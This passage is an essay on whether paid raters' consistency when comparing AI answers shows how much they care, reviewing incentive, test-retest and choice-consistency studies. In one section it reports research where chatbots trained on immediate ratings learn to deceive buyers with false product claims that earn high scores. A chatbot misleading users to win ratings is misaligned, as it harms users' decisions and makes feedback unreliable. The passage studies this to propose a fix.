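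In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin and colleagues (2013) found that the size of a performance bonus did not by itself affect the quality of work or workers' effort. But when workers did two tasks of the same type in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger than the first and fell if it was smaller. People seem to judge a bonus against what they have recently earned, so raising a bonus may have more effect than setting it high from the start.

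Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared social and financial incentives in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. According to Ho and colleagues, the study tested 14 schemes, four of which tied pay to performance. Of those four, only the one that penalized workers for disagreeing with others produced results significantly different from the control group's.

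When raters are paid to match each other's answers, thinking about what others will say may be a good way to find the right answer if there is one. But if the question is one of preference, the payment could make raters agree more with each other, and perhaps with themselves, while making their choices weaker evidence of what each of them wants.

Ho and colleagues argue that the bonuses in Shaw's study, 3 cents on top of a base of 30 cents, were too small to have much effect. In their own first experiment, 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article with 20 planted typos for 50 cents. Some learned after accepting the task that they would get an extra $1 whatever they did. Others would get the $1 only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. Both groups found about 1.3 more typos than workers without a bonus.

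The unconditional dollar probably helped because workers feared rejection. Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay. Among workers with no bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it (p = 0.015). The conditional bonus was a cheaper way to get the improvement, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

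In a follow-up, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, but workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar of bonus. Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks to see where bonuses work.

| Task | Workers | Better work from people who took longer? | Effect of a $1 performance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Spotting differences between pictures | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers than under any flat payment |
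| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No significant effect |

Workers in the handwriting task were already 95% accurate without a bonus. In the speech task they were only 75% accurate, so they had room to improve but apparently couldn't do so by trying harder. This supports Camerer and Hogarth's view that pay helps when people lack effort. More effort probably helps with some parts of comparing AI answers but not others. Reading for longer can expose a false claim, but it may not settle which of two tones is better.

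Laux and colleagues varied both pay and the quality of the instructions. They had 307 people on Prolific sort 100 photographs of building entrances by whether they were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group received detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. A second group received a shorter, incomplete version, and a third received only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

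People with the detailed rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for people with the incomplete rules and 74.9% for people with the general standard. The bonus raised overall accuracy only from 78.2% to 80.1%, although people who could earn it spent 27% longer on each photograph. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only for people with the detailed rules.

The comparison favors the rules because one of the researchers had used them to label the photographs. Judging a gentle ramp without a handrail to be usable was reasonable under the general standard, but it counted as an error. So part of the 11-point gain came from telling people how the researchers would mark their answers. Detailed guidelines for comparing AI answers could make raters more consistent in the same way, but their verdicts would then reflect the guidelines more and their own preferences less.

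The size of the bonus relative to the base pay is also unclear. Laux and colleagues report base pay of £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes, but the instructions to participants gave it as £4.50 an hour. At that rate, participants would have earned about 35 pence for the task, and the bonus would have been more than eight times the base pay instead of two-thirds of it.

### Choices that ignore the payoffs

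A small effect of pay could mean that most people are already trying, or that many ignore the payoffs. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson, 2021) estimated how many people ignore them. It compared 74 students in a laboratory in Pittsburgh with 548 workers on MTurk and 385 people on Prolific.

Everyone played four games in which two people each choose between two options, A and B. In two of the games, one option was better for both the chooser and the pair as a whole. In one of these, choosing A earned a player $17 instead of $16 if the partner chose A, and $12 instead of $10 if the partner chose B. Choosing A also gave the partner more. Selfish and generous players should therefore make the same choice, and anyone who chose the other option had probably not understood the game or not looked at it.

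| | Laboratory | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the worse option in at least one of the two games | 10.8% | 12.2% | 36.9% |
| Estimated share who ignored the payoffs | 14% | 20% | 59% |

The second row is higher because it includes people who chose at random but happened to choose well in both games, which a random chooser does a quarter of the time. The 10.8% of laboratory participants who made a visible mistake are therefore about three-quarters of those choosing at random, so an estimated 14% chose at random. The MTurk estimate includes 8% who took whichever option came first. All the MTurk workers had approval ratings of at least 95% and had answered questions to show that they understood the payoffs.

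The laboratory students also played for higher stakes. One of their four games was certain to be paid out, while online participants had only a one-in-ten chance of this. Choosing the worse option cost $1 to $5 if the game counted, so it cost online participants 2.5 to 12.5 cents on average. But the noise on MTurk probably had more to do with who the participants were than with the stakes, because people on Prolific faced the same odds and did nearly as well as the students.

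This kind of noise would greatly shrink the differences in value that a reward model fits. Suppose that attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time (log-odds of 2.2). If 20% of raters answer at random, A wins 82% of comparisons and the log-odds fall to 1.5. If 59% do, A wins 66% and the log-odds fall to 0.7. In the second case, the fitted gap would shrink by more than two-thirds, although the attentive raters cared just as much as before.

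The other two games were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting but the pair earns more if both cooperate. They tested how people respond when the payoffs change. The temptation to defect was weaker in one game, and earlier laboratory results suggested that cooperation would be about 14 percentage points higher there. The students cooperated more in that game, but on Prolific cooperation was only 1 point higher.

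Gupta and colleagues then recruited another 125 people on Prolific and added games with much stronger temptations. Cooperation differed by 26 points between the most and least tempting games, about half the difference they expected in a laboratory. So online participants react to payoffs, but the payoffs may have to change drastically to produce a visible effect. If an experiment raised raters' bonuses slightly and found no effect, larger bonuses might still have one.

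### The same rater and the same pair, a second time

The most direct test of consistency is to show a rater the same pair of answers again. In the memory study, ten participants came back after three days and compared 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They had marked each preference as "much better" or "slightly better".

| First verdict | Pairs | Preferred the same answer again |
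|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

This is lower than the 76% that Spicer and colleagues found when people chose between gambles over three days. But the raters could also say the answers were about the same, and changing from a preference to a tie counted as a disagreement. In the full study, 18% of verdicts were ties. Someone who chose at random but gave that many ties would agree with an earlier preference only 41% of the time, so the raters did better than the table suggests.

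If we ignore ties and assume all the pairs were equally clear, 68% agreement implies that a rater picks her preferred answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same calculation, she picks it 85% of the time for "much better" pairs and 71% for "slightly better" ones. If the sensitivity parameter is constant, the utility gap would be about twice as large for the "much better" pairs. But the samples are so small that chance could easily explain the difference.

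Because agreement was low, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it predicted 72.8% of verdicts. By the calculation above, even a perfect model of each rater's preferences would be right only about 85% of the time, because raters don't always follow their own preferences. Dropping the closer pairs gives cleaner data but leaves out the choices where raters are least sure what they want.

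Raters give the same judgment again more often when they have something definite to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, people rated how similar two answers were, then rated the same pair again after a delay, with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. This is a stricter test than choosing the same side twice, but people were rating similarity, not saying which answer they preferred.

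Reversing the order of the two answers when a pair is repeated helps to separate real consistency from habit. A rater who always picks the answer on the left will agree with herself every time if the order stays the same, and never if it is reversed. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that this habit was rare on Prolific but affected about one in twelve people on MTurk.

Earlier work on labeling tasks also found that people disagree with their own earlier labels, though usually less than with other people's. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people rated the same images again after five months. The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.79, compared with about 0.67 between different people.

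*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an exception. Two people scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Each person's second scores correlated more strongly with the other's second scores (0.68) than with their own first scores. They may have come to understand the task in the same way, but the set included texts on which their first scores differed by more than 50 points, and such large gaps tend to shrink on a second try even if nobody learns anything.

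*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines ratings in existing datasets. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the typical rater's scores differed that much on about a third of the pairs. This is weaker evidence of noise than different scores for the same item would be, because similar prompts can deserve different scores.

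Raters may not remember their choices even minutes later. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on Prolific compared AI answers. The researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices, so that people had to justify answers they had rejected. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

Missing a swap doesn't show that these raters didn't care which answer won. In the original version of this experiment, which used photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went unnoticed, so paid raters aren't the only people who miss them. Some people who reported nothing unusual also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that the choice had some basis. The experiment shows that people can be poor at tracking which answer they chose, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently the next time.

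No published experiment appears to have varied what raters stand to gain or lose and then measured how often they give the same verdict when they see the same pair of AI answers again. Ho and colleagues varied pay, as did Laux and colleagues, but both checked the work against an answer key. The studies that repeated pairs didn't vary pay.

The accuracy figures allow only a rough estimate of how the bonus affected consistency. If people's errors were independent each time they judged a photograph, the bonus in the wheelchair study would have raised the rate at which they repeated their own answers from about 66% to 68%. If they misread the same photographs in the same way every time, the bonus would have changed that rate less, because their answers were already consistent.

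### Users, and people who see the consequences

A user who asked a question has more reason to care about the answer than a hired rater does. The participants in the memory study were paid raters, but they compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT themselves. They said which answer they would prefer to receive. Only one answer in each comparison drew on personal details from their ChatGPT history and recent life.

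With ordinary instructions to the model, the 87 users preferred the personalized answer 38.7% of the time and the other answer 41.9%. An AI judge with access to the same personal details chose the personalized answer much more often than the users did. It predicted the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. An outside judge can therefore misjudge what users want even when it has many of their personal details.

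But this doesn't show that users are more consistent than other raters. Users made the same choice again 68% of the time on their own questions, but nobody asked strangers to judge the same pairs twice. Little depended on the answers, either, because the users had already asked these questions once and were now being paid to compare new replies.

Users can also be wrong about whether an answer has helped them, because they usually judge it before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a chatbot for misleading them. Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues score buying one without 8K as −1, buying one with 8K as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, and buying nothing as 0.

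If a chatbot falsely claims that an expensive television has 8K, a person who buys it scores −1 instead of the 0.8 they would score if the claim were true. A buyer who is 90% sure of the claim expects a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 and will probably rate the conversation highly. Training on that rating encourages more false claims.

To fix this, they ask for feedback after the consequences are known, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A second model simulates what the user would do and what would happen next, and the judge sees this outcome before comparing two conversations. In training, the judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the training results are not direct evidence about human raters.

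They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people from Prolific. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

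| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before seeing how the purchase turned out. These ratings did not correlate significantly with the outcome for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they did for the other one (p = 0.0005). Immediate ratings therefore don't show whether a chatbot is honest, though they can be informative when it is.

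Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a standard deviation of 0.94 before people knew the outcome and 1.55 afterward. People agreed with one another more when they knew less, because they had received similarly encouraging answers. The narrower spread was therefore not a sign of better judgment.

The purchases were hypothetical and the researchers supplied the requirements, so nobody had to live with a bad television. Learning about the consequences therefore didn't change what people stood to lose. Each person also rated one conversation before and after learning something new, so a change in rating reflects the new information and doesn't measure choice noise. Testing whether people judge more consistently when they must live with the answer would require giving some of them real consequences and asking all of them the same question twice.

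## What a rater's consistency can show about caring

Nobody has measured how raters' consistency responds to their own stakes, so anyone who wants to know how much raters care has to infer it from their choices. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because careful comparison is tiring, and in the effort model of the auction experiments people do more of it when more depends on the result. A rater who doesn't care which answer users receive has little reason to read both to the end. Raters who do care should therefore be more common among those who read carefully and so tend to repeat their verdicts.

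The lottery experiments showed that one person's choices are also steadier when her preference is stronger. *The gradual nature of economic errors* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2022) found the same pattern in tasks with a right answer. So if a rater picks A over B 90% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, she probably sees a bigger difference between A and B than between C and D.

Comparing two different raters takes something more, a unit of value that both of them share. Economists have had a candidate since 1881.

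### Just-noticeable differences as a unit of value

In experiments on perception, a just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using these differences to add up people's happiness. "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable," he wrote. Argenziano and Gilboa give a modern argument for his proposal in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018).

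They start from an example by Duncan Luce. Hardly anyone can tell a cup of coffee without sugar from one with a single grain, or a cup with one grain from a cup with two. A person is therefore indifferent at every step, but most people are not indifferent between no sugar and a spoonful. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ

where δ is the person's threshold. Ordinary consumer theory allows any relabeling of utilities that keeps the options in the same order. Here the choices also fix roughly how many thresholds lie between two options, so they show how strong a preference is in units of δ.

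In the logit formula, one just-noticeable difference corresponds to λΔu = ln 3, or 1.10, because someone who picks the better option 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. Rater 1 picks A 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, so A is exactly two just-noticeable differences better than B. For rater 2, who picks A 60% of the time, A is only 0.37 of one better. Dividing a Bradley–Terry score gap by 1.10 therefore gives the number of just-noticeable differences.

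Argenziano and Gilboa argue that this count matches common moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra 100 meters between the parking spot and the door, while a healthy driver may not. An extra dollar a day is very noticeable to someone who is starving but not to someone who spends $500 a day. This difference supports taxing the rich at higher rates.

Their formal argument rests on one principle. If only one person's situation changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does. Now raise one person's utility by exactly one threshold and leave everyone else alone. She is on the edge of noticing, so society must be on the edge too, which means that social welfare has risen by society's own threshold, δ₀. The same is true for every other person. One threshold therefore counts equally whoever it belongs to, and for changes made in whole thresholds

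social welfare = constant + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ

A person with a small threshold δᵢ gets a large weight.

Yew-Kwang Ng had reached a similar formula in 1975 from a different principle. Ng held that society should prefer x to y if at least half of the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would approve taking a cent from someone who doesn't notice the loss and giving it to someone who notices the gain. This feels like deception, and the unnoticed losses may add up.

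Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case where their rule looks unfair. Two people are to share two bottles of wine, one much better than the other. The connoisseur notices many steps of quality between them and the layperson notices few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, and that a model with several periods would give the layperson some. This reply doesn't help when the less sensitive person has no chance to learn. For example, a pharmacist notices many differences between two answers about a medicine that the patient misses, but the patient will be the one taking the medicine.

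The theorem also doesn't settle whether a just-noticeable difference (jnd) matters equally to everyone. Argenziano and Gilboa describe their principle as "one person, one jnd". This is a moral rule for counting people, and someone could accept it without believing that a jnd feels the same to everyone. Suppose a rater very slightly prefers shorter answers but judges length so precisely that she picks the shorter one 99.9% of the time. By this measure, she prefers it by 6.3 jnds, although she would hardly mind getting the longer one.

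A reward model that pools everyone's picks doesn't follow Edgeworth's rule anyway. Under that rule, which adds up just-noticeable differences, this rater's preference for the shorter answer would balance the preferences of 17 others who each pick the longer one 60% of the time. But if all 18 judge the pair equally often, the shorter answer wins only 43% of the pooled comparisons, so the model gives it the lower score. Pooling limits each rater's influence to her share of the comparisons, however consistent she is.

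### Who is consistent in a general population

Consistency can measure caring across people only if they are about equally skilled, pay equal attention for a given level of caring, and find the task equally hard. The best evidence on whether people are this similar comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands.

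In each of 25 rounds, each person divided a budget between two accounts, X and Y. The price of a point in each account varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and the person was paid €0.25 for each point in that account, up to €25.

Choi and colleagues tested whether each person's 25 choices fit a single ranking of the possible allocations. Suppose a point in X costs 1 and a point in Y costs 2 in one round, and a person with a budget of 100 buys 20 points in X and 40 in Y. In another round the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 in X and 20 in Y. Her second purchase would have cost only 80 in the first round, so choosing the first suggests she prefers it. But her first purchase would have cost only 80 in the second round, so choosing the second suggests the opposite. The contradiction disappears if each budget shrinks by 20%, so she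 scores 0.8, while someone with no contradictions scores 1.

The average score was 0.881. According to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the researchers, the median was 0.930 and a tenth of participants scored below 0.676. On average, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with low incomes. The better educated scored 2.6 points higher than the less educated, men 2.4 points higher than women, and the young 5.1 points higher than the old.

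How much people cared about the prize doesn't easily explain why those on low incomes were less consistent. A prize of up to €25 should matter at least as much to them as to people on higher incomes, and their time is usually worth less in the job market. If caring about the money had been the main cause, they should have been at least as consistent as everyone else.

Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of decision-making ability. In 517 households, they compared the score of the person who handled the finances with the household's wealth. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth (p = 0.017), after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Also adjusting for income from earlier years hardly changed this. Their interpretation is plausible, but the data can't rule out that people who care a lot about money might both save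 more and concentrate harder on a paid task.

A person can also get a high score while ignoring the prices. Someone who puts every point in account X gets a perfect 1, and 29 of the 1,182 people almost always chose the same extreme. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so the swap should not matter to someone who cares only about the money. With the mirrored choices included, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Showing a rater the same two AI answers again in reverse order works in the same way.

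### Consistent in an experiment, less so in a supermarket

If consistency were a general trait, like height, researchers could measure it once and adjust for it in every setting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested whether it is one with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices between two accounts, much like the Dutch participants. Chen and colleagues used the same method to score the consistency of each customer's monthly meat and vegetable purchases over two years.

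The average scores were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But people who scored high in one setting were not significantly more likely to score high in the other. The rank correlation was below 0.1, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

Part of the reason may be that supermarket choices are hard to score, and large measurement error can hide a real correlation. Chen and colleagues had to construct each person's monthly budget and prices from receipts, and people's tastes changed with the seasons. Their test for randomness classified 77% of people as approximately maximizing some utility in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket.

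The researchers ran a second experiment with 302 other customers, who divided money between two accounts and between themselves and a stranger, and chose between ham and tomatoes. Scores correlated at 0.41 between the accounts and stranger tasks, 0.31 between the accounts and food tasks, and 0.25 between the stranger and food tasks. Some of this correlation probably came from habits in using the same kind of screen. Of the people who tended to pick options near the middle in the accounts task, 45% did the same when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of the others.

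These results count against a single underlying skill, but they don't count against caring in the same way, because people can care about food and not about an experiment. The characteristics that predicted consistency are more informative. In the experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to make choices that were worse whatever their taste for risk. In the supermarket, people who shopped on ten more days a month scored about 2.4 points higher for consistency. They may care more about food, or they may have had more practice.

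Practice also helped within the experiment, where the average score rose from 0.967 in the first half of the rounds to 0.981 in the second. A rater who has compared thousands of answers may likewise be steadier than a beginner who cares more.

### How reliably the scores describe a person

A score can show how much someone cares only if that person gets a similar score each time. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this in eight data sets with more than 1,600 people in total. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from such differences, and 0 means that it all comes from error. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and those from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate.

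In their largest new study, 148 people decided 40 times how to split money with their best friend, then repeated the task. For the score used by Choi and colleagues, the intraclass correlation was between 0.43 and 0.52 when the choices were displayed the same way both times, depending on the display, and only about 0.4 between different displays. It was 0.51 for the 97 people who came back about five months later. Nitsch and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.50 between two halves of the Dutch data. The reliability of the full 25 rounds would probably be higher, roughly 0.67 by the usual correction for test length.

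The scores' low reliability seems to come from people differing little from one another, rather than from each person's score changing a lot. Most people were highly consistent, so small slips were enough to change their ranking. Assuming that someone was average predicted their next score about twice as well as using their own previous score. Letting people revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable.

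Raters may be easier to tell apart by their consistency than the people in the budget-choice studies. In the memory study, raters repeated their preference only 68% of the time, which leaves more room for differences, and a rater who makes thousands of comparisons provides far more data than 40 budget choices. But the budget-choice studies used a well-developed measure and still produced uncertain estimates for each person, so estimates of consistency from a few dozen AI comparisons per rater deserve no more confidence.

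### Four explanations for the same two raters

Comparisons recover only the product λΔu, so different combinations of caring and skill can produce rater 1's 90% and rater 2's 60%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds another term, a default that pushes the rater toward one answer whatever it is worth to her. This could be a habit of picking the longer answer. The log-odds are then

ln[P / (1 − P)] = λΔu + default

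The table gives four explanations of the same data. The utility gaps are in a common unit, as if we could see how much each rater cares.

| Explanation | Rater 1 (log-odds 2.20) | Rater 2 (log-odds 0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 cares more | gap 2.20, λ = 1 | gap 0.41, λ = 1 |
| Rater 1 is more skilled or attentive | gap 1, λ = 2.20 | gap 1, λ = 0.41 |
| Rater 2 cares three times as much | gap 1, λ = 2.20 | gap 3, λ = 0.14 |
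| Rater 1 has a habit and doesn't care | gap 0, default 2.20 | gap 1, λ = 0.41 |

Rater 1 could even prefer B. If her gap were −1 with λ = 1, a default of 3.20 in favor of A would still make her pick A 90% of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves more generally that for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the comparisons perfectly. More comparisons or a larger reward model can't resolve this ambiguity without a further assumption or another kind of data.

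### How much consistency should change our minds

Consistency can be evidence that a rater cares even if it has other possible explanations. The strength of that evidence depends on how common consistency is among raters who don't care.

Suppose that 30% of raters care which answer wins, and that 70% of those who care are highly consistent, compared with 50% of the rest. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. In a group of 100 raters, 21 care and are highly consistent, while 35 are highly consistent without caring. So learning that a rater is highly consistent raises the probability that she cares from 30% to 21/56, or 37.5%.

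The gain is small because consistency is only 1.4 times as common among raters who care (70% against 50%). To raise the probability that a rater cares from 30% to 75%, consistency would have to be seven times as common among those who care, for example 70% against 10%. That could happen if the task were so tedious that almost nobody would do it carefully without caring, and if no simple rule produced consistent answers. Comparing two AI answers isn't such a task, because a rater who doesn't care can easily be consistent by always picking the longer one.

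Learning that she is also highly consistent on a second set of pairs would add less evidence than it seems to, because a rater who follows a simple rule will follow it again. It would help more to include pairs where the longer answer is clearly worse, to catch raters who just pick the longer answer. If this exposed 20 of the 35 consistent raters who don't care and none of the 21 who do, the probability that a remaining rater cares would rise to 21/36, or 58%.

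### When the rater has nothing at stake

A rater who won't receive the answer can still have reasons to prefer one. Suppose her effective utility gap has three parts:

Δu = s × (gap for herself) + a × (gap for the user) + Δe

Here s is the chance that she will have to live with the answer, a is the weight she gives to a stranger's interest, and Δe is the satisfaction of supporting one answer over the other, as in the voting example. For a typical rater, s is zero, so only the first part disappears.

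Suppose that rater 2 has a λ of 0.41, that A is 10 units better than B for whoever receives it, and that she counts a stranger's interest at a tenth of her own. With nothing at stake herself, her effective gap is 1 and she picks A 60% of the time. If she had to take the medicine too, the gap would be 11 and she would pick A 99% of the time. Her 60% reflects how much weight she gives to strangers, and is little evidence of how much the answer matters to the person who gets it.

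Concern for others may keep some people consistent. In the London gambling experiment, people who cared about sharing equally responded to the amounts as strongly when they chose for a stranger as when they chose for themselves. A rater may also think about how many people her verdict could affect, since millions may use the model even though a single comparison changes it very little.

Pride in the work is different, because it gives a rater a reason to take care whichever answer wins. It should make her steadier on every kind of pair, while concern for users should make her steadier mainly where users have more to lose, such as on answers about doses. Comparing her consistency across kinds of pairs could therefore help tell the two motives apart. But a dangerous dose may also be easier to spot than a clumsy phrase, so she could be steadier on answers about doses even if concern for users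 played no part.

Some people are consistent even when nothing is at stake. Nitsch and colleagues' participants divided imaginary money, so nobody gained or lost anything, but their choices were far more consistent than random ones would be. In the first study, 22 of the 53 participants said they had tried to share fairly and 20 said they had tried to make the total as large as possible, and rules like these are easy to follow without any stakes.

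### What different remedies would identify

Many researchers give each rater a separate sensitivity parameter to account for differences between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this parameter as a measure of reliability or expertise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates it from the rater's characteristics. Like the competency model of Shejole and colleagues, these methods assume that all raters share one set of scores, so a rater who is consistent because she cares about the subject is recorded only as highly reliable.

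The review also notes that using a single parameter for each rater assumes it stays the same in every context. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor assumption, since people who were consistent about money were not especially consistent about meat and vegetables. Newer models let the parameter vary with the type of context, but they need more data from each rater.

Asking for scores instead of comparisons shifts the problem to how raters use the scale. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some raters use only a narrow part of a 0–100 scale while others use all of it. It estimates each rater's stretch and baseline so that differences in scale use aren't mistaken for differences in quality when scores are pooled. But a rater who gives two items 55 and 50 where another gives them 90 and 40 may be cautious with numbers, or may see less difference between the items.

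Shared reference items add information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's average value from the spread around it, but two absolute judgments can. The same arithmetic works for a single rater. Suppose her opinion of an answer varies around an average r with standard deviation s, and she calls it "acceptable" when her opinion is above 0 and "good" when it is above 1. If she says "acceptable" 84% of the time and "good" 50%, then under a normal distribution r is 1 and s is 1. Another rater who says "acceptable" 69% of the time and "good" 50% values the answer equally on average (r is 1) but is twice as noisy (s is 2).

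This works only if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing to both. It also measures how good they think the answer is, which can differ from how much they care that someone receives it.

Reference pairs with a known right answer, such as two replies that differ only by a planted error, test attention and skill more directly than consistency does. If raters 1 and 2 both catch 95% of such errors, general carelessness probably doesn't explain rater 2's 60% on another pair. A lack of skill with that kind of answer could still explain it, so the reference pairs need to resemble the pairs in question.

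Making raters give something up to express caring is a more direct way to learn about it. For example, each rater could choose five of her 50 verdicts to count double. Doubling one means giving up the chance to double another, so her choices suggest which pairs matter most to her, though they may instead reflect where she is most certain. They don't show whether she cares more than another rater does, because everyone has five.

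Charging raters money gives a common currency, but the same amount can be worth more to one rater than to another. A rater who gives up 50 cents so that her verdict counts gives up 15 minutes' pay if she earns $2 an hour, but about two minutes' pay if she earns $14. Argenziano and Gilboa hoped to solve this problem with just-noticeable differences.

Randomizing the stakes avoids comparing different people. Researchers could decide by lottery, pair by pair, whether a rater will have to use the answer she picks, and then show her the same pairs again in reverse order. Her skill and habits are the same on average in both conditions, so a difference in repeat agreement must come from the stakes. If agreement is 68% without stakes, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73% would require about 1,300 repeated pairs in each condition, even if every pair is independent. The memory study had 75 repeated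 pairs in total.

If agreement rose with the stakes, that would show that stakes affect how consistently people choose, but not whether people see a larger gap between the options or try harder. Recording how long they take would help separate these explanations, since a larger gap usually speeds up a choice and more care slows it down. If agreement didn't rise, the raters might already care as much as they can, or their noise might come from something that effort can't reduce.

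Such an experiment should also record which answer each rater picks. Suppose a rater chooses the cautious medical answer 90% of the time when a stranger will receive it, and the franker one 90% of the time when she will receive it herself. Her repeat agreement would be 82% in both conditions, so we could tell that the stakes had changed what she wanted only by looking at which answer she usually picked.
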